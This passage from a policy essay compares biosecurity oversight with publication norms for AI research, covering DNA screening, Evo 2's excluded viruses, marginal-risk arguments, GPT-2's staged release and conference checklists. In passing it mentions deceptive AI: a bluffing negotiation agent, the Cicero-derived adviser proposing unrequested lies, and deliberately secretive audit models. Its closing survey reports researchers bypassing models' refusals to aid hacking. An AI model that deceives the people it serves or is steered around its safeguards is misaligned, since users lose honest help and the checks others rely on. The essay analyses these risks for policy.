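Suppose rules like those of 2024 had covered the imaginary Harbour group. Before training Harbour, the group would have told its funder that the agent might learn to bluff. The university might have allowed the project on condition that the group publish the paper but keep the weights on its own machines. Somebody would have decided whether to release the code long before anyone wrote "for research only" in a README.

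An early decision avoids the advisory board's position with the H5N1 papers, when at least two laboratories and two journals already had the results. It also comes before the researchers have spent years on the work and want credit for it. The weakness is that people must predict what a project will produce. Emergent misalignment, for instance, surprised the researchers who discovered it. In biology, scientists must stop and report surprises, and AI developers could follow the same rule during training. But they would need tests that reveal the dangerous ability, and they can miss things that users discover later.

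### What an AI list would catch

A list works reasonably well for germs because they have names and change slowly compared with software. Even so, the 15-agent list did not cover horsepox. The government has now replaced lists with a description of dangerous outcomes, which leads to much more argument about what is covered.

AI regulators would probably have to start with outcomes, since a list of named models would be out of date within months. But judging by outcomes could easily catch the wrong systems. Any list of worrying abilities would have included Cicero's, although the agent was of little use outside Diplomacy. The first LLaMA might have passed as a text predictor, but people soon built chatbots on it. The danger of a general model depends heavily on what people later add to it, which a reviewer can't see at the start.

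A rule about outcomes would also catch defensive research, such as AuditBench's deliberately secretive models. Vaccine research raises the same difficulty when scientists have to work with a dangerous virus to protect people from it. The 2024 policy allowed approval of such work if the benefits justified the risks. A flat ban leaves less room for that judgement, although under the 2026 policy officials must weigh possible medical benefits when deciding what the ban covers.

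### Laboratories, DNA orders and computers

In biology, barriers to misuse remain after information becomes public. Someone who reads an H5N1 paper still needs a suitable laboratory, the right materials and a lot of practice. US law also controls who may possess the most dangerous germs and toxins, and those regulations apply to private companies as well as universities.

The government is strengthening the synthetic-DNA part of that defence. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, who must check each customer and screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous germs or toxins. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. The policy takes full effect in October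 2027.

The policy does not cover private buyers. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do. NTI wants Congress to require screening across the whole market, which major American suppliers also support.

An AI developer has no comparable place to check people once the weights are public. Computing power comes closest, since training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a government can find out who buys them. Running or adapting an existing model takes far less computing power, as Stanford's Alpaca showed. A limit on computing power could therefore keep people from building a powerful model but do almost nothing to stop them from using one they had downloaded.

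CyberStrikeAI is a partial exception, because a company that hosts the language model it uses can close an attacker's account, much as a DNA supplier can refuse an order. But switching to an open-weight model is probably easier than finding another DNA supplier or a machine without controls.

### A funder's power over the people it pays

A research funder avoids most of the problems that a licence holder faces in court. It knows the scientist's name and employer, has a signed agreement and can stop paying. The university also has an incentive to supervise its staff, because one laboratory's violation can affect the university's other grants.

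The audits add something that research-only licences lack almost entirely, which is a fair chance that someone will check. If reviewers audited a random 25% of certificates every year, a scientist who signed one false certificate a year for four years would face at least one audit with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ ≈ 68%

The policy makes 25% a maximum, so the real chance may be much lower, and an auditor might fail to spot the problem.

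Public funders of AI could use the same approach. DARPA paid for much of the University of Maryland's work with Cicero, so it could have required a review before the group released any tool capable of deception. That requirement would not have bound people who downloaded what Maryland released, and it would not have covered Meta's original release, which Meta paid for itself.

Rules tied to federal funding cover much of American academic biology because it depends on federal grants, but they would miss much of AI development, which is privately funded. Meta, Microsoft and ThreatBook would not lose a research grant by ignoring a funder's rules. The 2026 biology policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and warns that failing to do so could affect their later eligibility for funding and contracts. A large AI company that sells services to the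 government might take that warning seriously, but a developer who publishes a hacking tool under a false name would not be risking any funding or contracts.

### What biologists can and cannot recall

Biologists can destroy a physical sample. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks or sent them to the two official stores. This was possible because a limited number of laboratories held the virus, each in a freezer, although nobody can be certain that every vial was found. Model weights spread much faster, as the LLaMA leak showed.

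Published information is no easier to recall in biology than in AI. If *Science* withdrew Fouchier's paper, readers would still have their copies. The horsepox case also showed that destroying samples gives less protection once people can rebuild a virus from information. The remaining difference is how much work it takes to use what has been published, since applying a biology paper can require years of laboratory work, while a downloaded model may be ready to use the same afternoon.

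If publishing a biology paper turns out to be a mistake, officials still have some chance to control materials. A developer that publishes weights has few decisions left to make about them. I therefore think AI developers need a decision before release more than biologists do, even though biologists are the ones who have one.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Biological AI models fall between the two systems because they are files that anyone can copy, but they deal with the same dangerous agents that biology reviewers worry about. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational work that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy leaves purely computational research outside its ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules would apply to someone who then made a designed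 organism in a federally funded laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a group of federal agencies would monitor the field instead. For now, therefore, developers mostly decide for themselves what to restrict.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, made that decision for Evo 2 in February 2025. Evo 2 learned patterns in DNA from a large collection of genomes, much as a language model learns patterns in text. Researchers can use it to predict whether a mutation is harmful or to propose new DNA sequences. Arc and its partners released the weights, the code and the training data, but they had trained the model without viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. In their tests, the model performed poorly on those viruses, as they intended.

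Excluding certain viruses from Evo 2's training data is a better restriction than a line on a model card, because someone who copies the weights and discards the documentation still gets a model that has not learned from those viruses. But scientists with good reasons to use Evo 2 to study a human virus also get poor results.

In 2025, Black, Hanke and colleagues restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on the kind of data Arc had excluded. The exclusion gives less protection than it seems to because many virus genomes are in public databases, where scientists need them to track outbreaks. It will still stop a casual user and may slow down a group with little experience of training models. But a capable team can get around it, and Arc cannot prevent this now that the weights are public.

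The finding concerns what the model can predict, and nobody is publicly known to have made a harmful virus with it. Improving a model's predictions is also far from producing a working organism, but the gap may be narrowing. In September 2025, scientists reported using Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria and pose no direct threat to people.

### The protein data that only vetted applicants can see

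In October 2025 *Science* published a study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or at companies that make or screen DNA. DNA suppliers check orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. The team asked whether AI design tools could rewrite a harmful protein so that screening software would miss it but it might still work. They tested this only on computers and made none of the proteins. Some of the screening software missed many of the redesigned versions.

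The team treated this as a security flaw and worked privately with screening companies for months before publishing, so suppliers had a chance to install a fix before the public learned of the weakness. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The 2026 screening policy builds on the same idea by having a federal standards agency test screening software by trying to defeat it.

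The published article explains the problem and the general approach, but IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and some of the code. Applicants must give their identity, institution and reason for wanting the material. Reviewers then decide whether to grant access and at which level, since some files are more sensitive than others, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use them. The arrangement also allows the restrictions to be lifted if the data stop being dangerous, and another custodian to take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

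This arrangement is very close to what the journals had wanted for the bird flu (H5N1) papers in 2012, when nobody could say who would hold the missing details or decide who should get them. It is easier to set up for the protein data because fewer people need them, mainly companies and researchers who build screening software, whereas the H5N1 findings mattered to health agencies worldwide. It would have been harder still for LLaMA, which had thousands of legitimate applicants and far more people who just wanted a free language model.

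No leak of the restricted data seems to have become public, which is encouraging, but the scheme is little more than a year old and an approved applicant could still pass the files on. IBBIS can't rule this out any more than Meta could, but it has fewer recipients and knows who they are. The restriction also can't stop a skilled group from redesigning proteins itself with public tools. It mainly denies that group a ready-made collection and the knowledge of which versions once got past the screening.

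## What decides whether publishing AI research helps or harms?

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues could publish their study of DNA screening fairly safely because screening companies had already fixed most of the weakness it described. When a dangerous finding has no ready fix, the effect of publishing it depends largely on what attackers could already do and how quickly everyone else can protect themselves.

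### What each side gains from a paper

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out these conditions for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 started an argument about openness. They compared what attackers and defenders could do with and without a publication.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't use it, either because they never read research or because they lack the skill or equipment the attack requires. Publication therefore makes the biggest difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it.

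Who benefits most from a release depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight is most useful to highly skilled groups, which can write the code themselves. The published outline of the poker program Pluribus, for instance, was mainly useful to strong programmers. Finished code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders benefit from a paper only if it tells them something new. Even a new warning achieves little unless an effective defence is possible, somebody works on it, and people adopt it. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the site's code, but a defence that requires millions of people to replace their locks or change their habits may never spread.

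Shevlane and Dafoe also noticed that the defenders in AI are often large technology companies with their own research teams. Facebook could probably discover a new way to fake posts without reading about it in a paper, but a small-time fraudster probably couldn't, so the fraudster would gain more from publication than Facebook.

### Software patches and human habits

Both sides of the GPT-2 argument borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. A University of Washington team that had built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, defended openness. It argued that attackers would easily build their own version and that defenders needed one to study.

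These arguments work well for software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. Once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch, publishing the flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers.

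Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a discovery about door locks. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Many AI harms are more like flaws in locks than flaws in software. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. That habit is useful in ordinary life, and no update can remove it. A company could try to detect synthetic voices, but it might have to monitor its employees' calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When the Grover team removed the fake articles its detector caught, the remaining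 ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They reasoned from general features of the field and did not measure the effects of any particular release. Their conclusion fits agents for security testing less well than some other AI systems, because these agents mostly exploit weaknesses that an organisation can repair.

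### Marginal risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) focused more on what critics of open-weight models had to prove. They considered marginal risk, the risk these models add beyond that of closed models, web searches and other existing technology. The group included many academics, as well as employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host such models.

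They set out six steps for assessing a claim of harm. Suppose somebody claims that releasing a voice-cloning model will increase telephone fraud.

1. *Name the threat.* The critic has to say who would do what, and with what resources. Here, a small gang phones pensioners and pretends to be their grandchildren.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Gangs already make such calls without cloning anyone's voice, and some pay for commercial cloning services.
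3. *Describe the existing defences.* Banks delay suspicious transfers, and some families ring back to check.
4. *Show what the release adds.* The critic needs evidence that the gang would steal more with the open model than with the tools it already has.
5. *Consider new defences.* Banks might lengthen the delay, or families might agree on a password.
6. *State the assumptions.* The answer may depend on how much commercial cloning costs, or on how good the next model is.

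Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the danger.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For sexual images of people made without their consent, they found that open models added considerable risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But users could tune an open model to depict a particular person, and others could then use the tuned model without any skill, sometimes on a phone. There were already documented victims. Since nobody could recall the general models, the researchers recommended acting against the tuned versions and the people distributing the images.

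They judged the added risk to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the group knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. In the sixth step, they stated their assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers.

That assumption is less secure in 2026. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines' account of its release policy, Anthropic reported in April that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Defenders with access to closed models still have a lead, but that lead has shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best open models in mid-2026 matched closed ones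 that were four to seven months older, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The group's low rating from 2024 relied on its stated assumption, so it needs a fresh assessment.

### The case for openness

The best argument for openness is that secrecy leaves a few companies to decide who may study a powerful technology, what they may ask and how long the evidence stays available. Those who make this argument accept that some people will misuse open models.

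Scientists need to be able to repeat experiments. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire their closed models, after which outsiders can't rerun the same tests. A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can repeat a test years later. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, as Park and colleagues did with Cicero.

Safety researchers particularly need model weights. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, could not have searched for hidden behaviours through an ordinary chat service. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open-weight models for some of its work. A company can close the account of someone who tests its hosted model in ways it dislikes, but a researcher with a copy of the weights doesn't need permission to remove the safeguards and report what happens.

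Openness also spreads power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for its users. Few others can build a rival, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With open weights, a university can adapt a model to a minority language, or a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing a concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

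Critics can reply that companies could give the weights only to vetted researchers. This would preserve much of the safety research, and an independent body could choose the researchers so that companies didn't pick their own critics. But it would do little for the university or the hospital, because no committee could vet every small organisation with a good use for a model.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits also have limits. Weights alone don't let a researcher trace a model's biases to its training data, and open models don't reduce a few companies' control over AI chips. The economic gains are largely undocumented. But neither their six steps nor Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis includes any of these benefits, so a release that slightly increases misuse may still be worth making.

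### One release with three possible results

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers have built an agent that breaks into a booking system used by many hospitals. There are 100 criminal groups that would use such an agent if they had one, and each would break into one hospital a month until the hospitals installed a fix. Let c be the share of these groups that could get an equally good tool without the release. If the researchers keep the agent private, the fix takes 12 months, because few people are working on the problem. If they publish it, the fix takes T months. The expected numbers of break-ins are

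without release: 100 × c × 12

with release: 100 × T

Publishing reduces the number of break-ins if T is less than 12 × c.

| Groups that could act anyway | Time to fix after release | Break-ins without release | Break-ins with release | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 months | 900 | 400 | 500 fewer |
| 75% | 10 months | 900 | 1,000 | 100 more |
| 10% | 4 months | 120 | 400 | 280 more |

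The agent is the same in every row, but releasing it reduces harm if most of the criminals already had something similar and the hospitals respond quickly, and increases harm if either condition fails. If publication doesn't speed up the defence at all, as may be true of cloned voices, T stays at 12 and the release can't reduce harm, however many attackers already had a similar tool.

A research-only disclaimer can't change what criminals could have done without the release. It has to reduce the number who act because of it. In the bottom row, 90 of the 100 groups get their first working tool from the researchers. If a share d of them obeyed the disclaimer, the number of break-ins would be

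(10 + 90 × (1 − d)) × 4

To bring this down to the 120 that would have happened anyway, d, the share of newly equipped criminals who read the warning and give up, would have to be about 78%. The disclaimer might also slow the defence. If a ban on commercial use kept security firms away and the fix took five months instead of four, d would have to be 84%.

Giving defenders the agent first would achieve much more. If they had it for four months before anyone else and nobody leaked it, only the ten groups with their own tools would be attacking in that time. They would carry out 40 break-ins, and the fix would be ready by the public release.

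Z.ai, a Chinese developer, tried something similar in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. It first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone could download the model by late September, so the partners had at most a few weeks' head start. By then Anthropic, which sells closed models, was calling it a major risk.

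Whether a few weeks is enough depends on how fast defenders can adapt, which people sharply disagree about. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used an earlier Z.ai model to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about large technology companies, but most hospitals probably can't adapt that quickly.

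### "Someone else would have published it"

Kapoor's group and Shevlane and Dafoe would estimate c differently. Kapoor's group compares a release with what is already available, so a model that only matches its rivals adds little risk. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard both the existing literature and the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make.

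Suppose ten laboratories have each built the hospital agent. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that the other nine are about to publish and that holding back would protect nobody. If all ten publish for that reason, there are 400 break-ins instead of 120, although no single release made the difference. Judging a release by its marginal effect is reasonable for a laboratory that really can't influence the others, but wrong for a journal, a funder or a government, because its rule applies to all ten.

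In 2025 this became the main objection to marginal risk. That January, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by marginal risk. But companies were starting to measure themselves against one another. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models. Under some of these frameworks, a company could weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

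Williams and colleagues doubt that this would leave the total risk unchanged, because that would require criminals to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Two companies with unsafe chatbots also expose more people to accidents than one does. The researchers compare the argument to one about five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each employer can say that the worker would have fallen ill without it, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

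*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, also from 2025, proposes that companies state the baseline they compare a model with. This could be the technology of 2023, before modern AI systems were widespread, or the most dangerous models already available. If every company chooses the second, each new model can look safe next to the last one while the total danger keeps growing. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* includes the same warning and still presents marginal risk as one approach, but no longer as a consensus.

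### Releases that become dangerous later

An estimate made on the day of release can also go out of date. Some people thought GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but other researchers soon built models that users could steer with a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the whole line of research that a paper belongs to. This advice is hard to follow because almost any advance in language models could contribute to something harmful.

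Z.ai's models show how short the interval can be. The company released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and made GLM-5.3 solely by training that model further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone else with the GLM-5.2 weights and enough skill and computing power could have tried the same. A security-testing agent can also become more dangerous without any change to its code, because its users can connect it to a better language model.

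OpenAI tried to account for later modification by users before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Wallace et al. (2026), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The altered versions were weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but the team concluded that the release would add little harm. This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, though it can't cover training methods that haven't been invented yet.

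The comparison with o3 also overlooks the importance of monitoring. OpenAI can see what people do with o3, but not what they do with a downloaded model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that fear of exposure had discouraged attackers from using the best closed models, and that GLM-5.2 had removed that fear. The attacker behind the Fortinet campaign used commercial models anyway, so fear of exposure didn't deter everyone. But an unmonitored model is still more useful to a criminal than a monitored one with the same test score.

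Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models against existing open ones before releasing them in 2026. It called a finding that a model is no more dangerous than its rivals "important but not sufficient", and it also considers whether the model makes harmful abilities easier to use and whether defenders are ready for it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends agreeing in advance on what should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation can still warn defenders and influence the next release.

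Most developers do far less than this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one met all its criteria for testing, and most met none. Few developers have tried to measure the added risk of open-weight models, which helps explain why Casper and colleagues still describe it as unclear.

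Both the 2020 and the 2024 analyses concentrate on people who intend harm, which is a serious gap for agents that can deceive. Pholus, the Diplomacy adviser built from Cicero, proposed lies to a player who hadn't asked for any. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their analysis could extend to such cases, with careless users in place of attackers. The best defence may be to repair the system before releasing it. A warning is also more likely to work on careless users than on attackers. A charity that wants the imaginary Harbour to bargain with its suppliers might well stop if it read in the README that the agent bluffs, but "for research only" doesn't include that information.

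## Have publication norms for AI research changed what is released?

Publication norms are shared expectations about what researchers should check, disclose or hold back before making their work public. They apply to the university group's decisions about whether to publish Harbour and in what form. They also apply to disclosing that the agent bluffs, which a charity that wants Harbour to bargain with its suppliers will learn only if the group tells it. Since 2019, these norms have influenced how a few prominent companies release their most capable models and what authors write in their papers. There is much less evidence that they have changed what most researchers put online.

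Some norms began with one company's example and others as formal proposals, such as the six recommendations in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. The main proposals differ in who has to act and in the consequences for not acting.

| Proposal | Who should act | When | If they ignore it |
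|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | Between one version and the next | Public criticism, at most |
| The Partnership's recommendations | Researchers, their managers, conferences and journals | From planning a project to reviewing the paper | Nothing, unless a conference makes them a rule |
| Conference rules | Authors | On submitting a paper | Possible rejection, and in serious cases further penalties |
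| Structured access | The developer, and then each user | Before and during use | Criticism for the developer, a closed account for the user |

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published a paper about it, but withheld the full model. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage in fluent English, and the company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. At first it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

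Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and studied the larger models with outside partners. In August, it planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. A developer that has already published everything can no longer decide to withhold a model. But OpenAI didn't specify how much misuse would stop the release, so outsiders had no way to hold it to its plan.

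The partners' research-only terms were much stricter than those in most licences. They could use the model only for internal research, could not pass it on, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. OpenAI could expect a few known universities to keep to a signed contract, but the same arrangement would have been impractical for thousands of users.

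The delay produced some useful evidence. In tests at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small gap between the two largest models weakened the case for holding back the full model. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and a skilled group would be unlikely to announce its plans on a public forum.

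Nine months passed without a known attack, more likely because GPT-2 was never very dangerous than because the caution worked. The full model has been public since November 2019, and no wave of fraud or propaganda followed. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." His institute had adopted a staged release for its own language model, Grover. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice, arguing that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

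### The students who rebuilt it

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a version and announced a release date, but decided against releasing it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. They convinced Leahy that a lone release would weaken a habit of caution that might matter for later, stronger models, though not that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

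It is unclear how much this decision kept from the public. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, Leahy admitted that the model wasn't identical to OpenAI's, because OpenAI hadn't published all the details, and that "rookie mistakes" had spoiled the evaluation. Still, this is one of the few documented cases of a publication norm changing what someone released.

The norm did not hold for long. Later in August, two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, including the weights. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the published code for Grover and collected similar training text by following links from Reddit. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it through a research programme. Their model performed about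 as well as OpenAI's on most standard text-prediction tests.

The Brown group argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that two beginners had just shown it wasn't. Like the Grover team, they thought defenders needed a copy, in their case to detect machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with questions, but failed. Leahy, who did talk to OpenAI, withheld his model. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a norm works better when someone explains it.

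A single exception can defeat a norm of restraint, just as it can defeat access restrictions like LLaMA's. The norm therefore becomes harder to sustain as more groups learn to build the same thing.

Staged release did not become standard even at OpenAI. The company introduced GPT-3 in 2020 through a hosted service and never published the weights. It released no further open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025. Safety was one of its reasons for hosting GPT-3, but a company can also charge for a hosted model. Solaiman observes that no standard interval exists between stages, and that serious research into a model's social effects can take weeks to years. A developer under commercial pressure can therefore call almost any delay a staged release.

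### Six recommendations without a penalty

The Partnership on AI wanted to make such experiments routine. It first asked individual researchers to state in every paper what their work contributes, what its consequences might be and how much computing it took. The computing figure helps readers estimate who else could build the same system, a question on which OpenAI and the Brown students had disagreed sharply. It also asked researchers to discuss consequences as a normal part of their work.

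Research managers should start reviewing consequences while a project is still an idea, when it is easiest to change. They should also praise staff who point out risks. Partnership on AI explained that researchers may fear losing funding or a race to publish if they draw attention to the dangers of their own work.

The remaining recommendations are for conferences and journals. Ordinary reviewers should judge whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, but leave it to a separate group, with experts from several fields, to consider whether the paper is too dangerous to publish. That group could propose removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

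This division of labour is sensible, because authors would disclose fewer risks if disclosing them could get a paper rejected. The Partnership saw a similar problem with its own rule of thumb that bigger advances call for more discussion. Authors might play down their advances to avoid the extra discussion.

It's hard to credit the recommendations with much of what happened next. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had announced its checklist about six weeks earlier, and the Partnership cited it as a model. The Partnership also encouraged the field to consider a counterpart to the US board that had advised on the bird flu papers, though it recognised that the board had reversed its advice. The paper could not make laboratories start their reviews earlier, and companies rarely published enough about their internal reviews for outsiders to check.

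### From an impact statement to question 11

Conferences have more power than an advisory paper because researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, which did not count towards the page limit. The following year it introduced a checklist that it had developed with dozens of researchers. The checklist drew on existing checklists for reproducible experiments and on standard formats for documenting datasets and models (NeurIPS, 2021).

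NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without one before review. But NeurIPS (2026) no longer requires a section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible harms, and can discuss them anywhere in the paper.

Question 11 requires authors to state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". They can answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification. The accompanying guidance suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters and calls for "a best faith effort", so a research-only disclaimer may be enough.

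How much thought goes into an answer depends on the authors. Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to plan and write computer programs in *CoRe-Code*, marked question 11 as not applicable, with the justification "It is not suitable for our topic." That may well be right, since they were improving fairly small models at ordinary programming tasks. To the question about benefits and harms to society, they answered yes and added only "Yes, we have done." One paper isn't evidence of how most authors behave, but it shows how little an author can write as a justification.

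The conference's code of ethics goes further by stating that researchers should disclose whether their approach could help someone deceive people for theft or fraud, or impersonate public figures. If the Harbour group had submitted a paper, it would have had to consider the information missing from its README. High-risk models should also come with safeguards, and licences should state their intended use and limits. Penalties for breaking the code can include withdrawing a paper's publication status and informing the author's employer.

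NeurIPS papers can also be flagged for ethical review. Under guidance from 2024, ethics reviewers check whether the concern is real and whether the authors have done enough about it, and the conference encourages reviewers to suggest ways to reduce the risk. This resembles the separate review that the Partnership recommended. The process gives reviewers a chance to change a release, but the rules don't show how often authors have changed one as a result.

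ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that EMNLP, a major conference on language technology, would print each accepted paper's completed checklist as an appendix. Publishing the answers might make authors more careful. Readers previously had no easy way to compare an author's promises with the released model.

All these rules apply when an author submits a paper, which may be too late. AI researchers often post papers and code online before a conference reviews them, and a rejection doesn't take them down. The rules also don't apply to people who never submit anything. OpenGPT-2 appeared as a blog post, and Ed1s0nZ didn't need a conference's approval to put CyberStrikeAI on GitHub.

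### What 54 papers on hacking agents did about misuse

The best evidence on how researchers treat dangerous agents comes from computer security. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Each agent could choose and carry out attacks, and its developers had tested it. The survey left out tests of existing models, chatbots that only give advice, and reports from companies.

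Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers by searching a database of published research, and 19 more by following citations of two influential early papers. They scored each one on eleven points, such as whether it discussed harm, how its authors protected their laboratory and whether they released the code. They rated most points as addressed fully, partly or not at all. For dual use, a general mention of possible abuse counted as partial, while a full score required a concrete example.

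Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers by the same rules, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement. This is better than relying on one reader, but choosing between "partly" and "fully" still takes judgement.

Of the 54 papers, 31 acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent, and eight described a concrete countermeasure. Restricting or withholding the code for security reasons counted as concrete, as did reporting a newly found weakness to whoever could fix it and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. General advice, such as keeping software up to date, didn't count.

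Half of the papers released material an attacker could use. Authors released source code for 21 agents and printed attack prompts for six more. Only four papers reported withholding or restricting the code for security reasons. The remaining 23 didn't mention whether the agent was available.

| | Released code or prompts (27 papers) | Did not release them (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged dual use | 19 | 12 |
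| Described a concrete countermeasure | 4 | 4 |
| Described any countermeasure, including general advice | 11 | 7 |

Authors who released their agents wrote more about misuse than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they owed readers an explanation. But most papers that acknowledged the danger also released the agent, and few offered specific help to the people it might be used against. Authors did much more to protect themselves, with 49 of the 54 papers describing precautions such as running the agent in an isolated network. These precautions prevent accidents during the experiment but don't stop someone who downloads the agent later from misusing it.

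In nine papers, the researchers bypassed a commercial or open model's refusals to help with hacking. None of the papers mentions telling the model's developer how this was done. Software researchers normally report comparable flaws, but the researchers in these papers seem to have regarded the bypass as an ordinary step in setting up the experiment.

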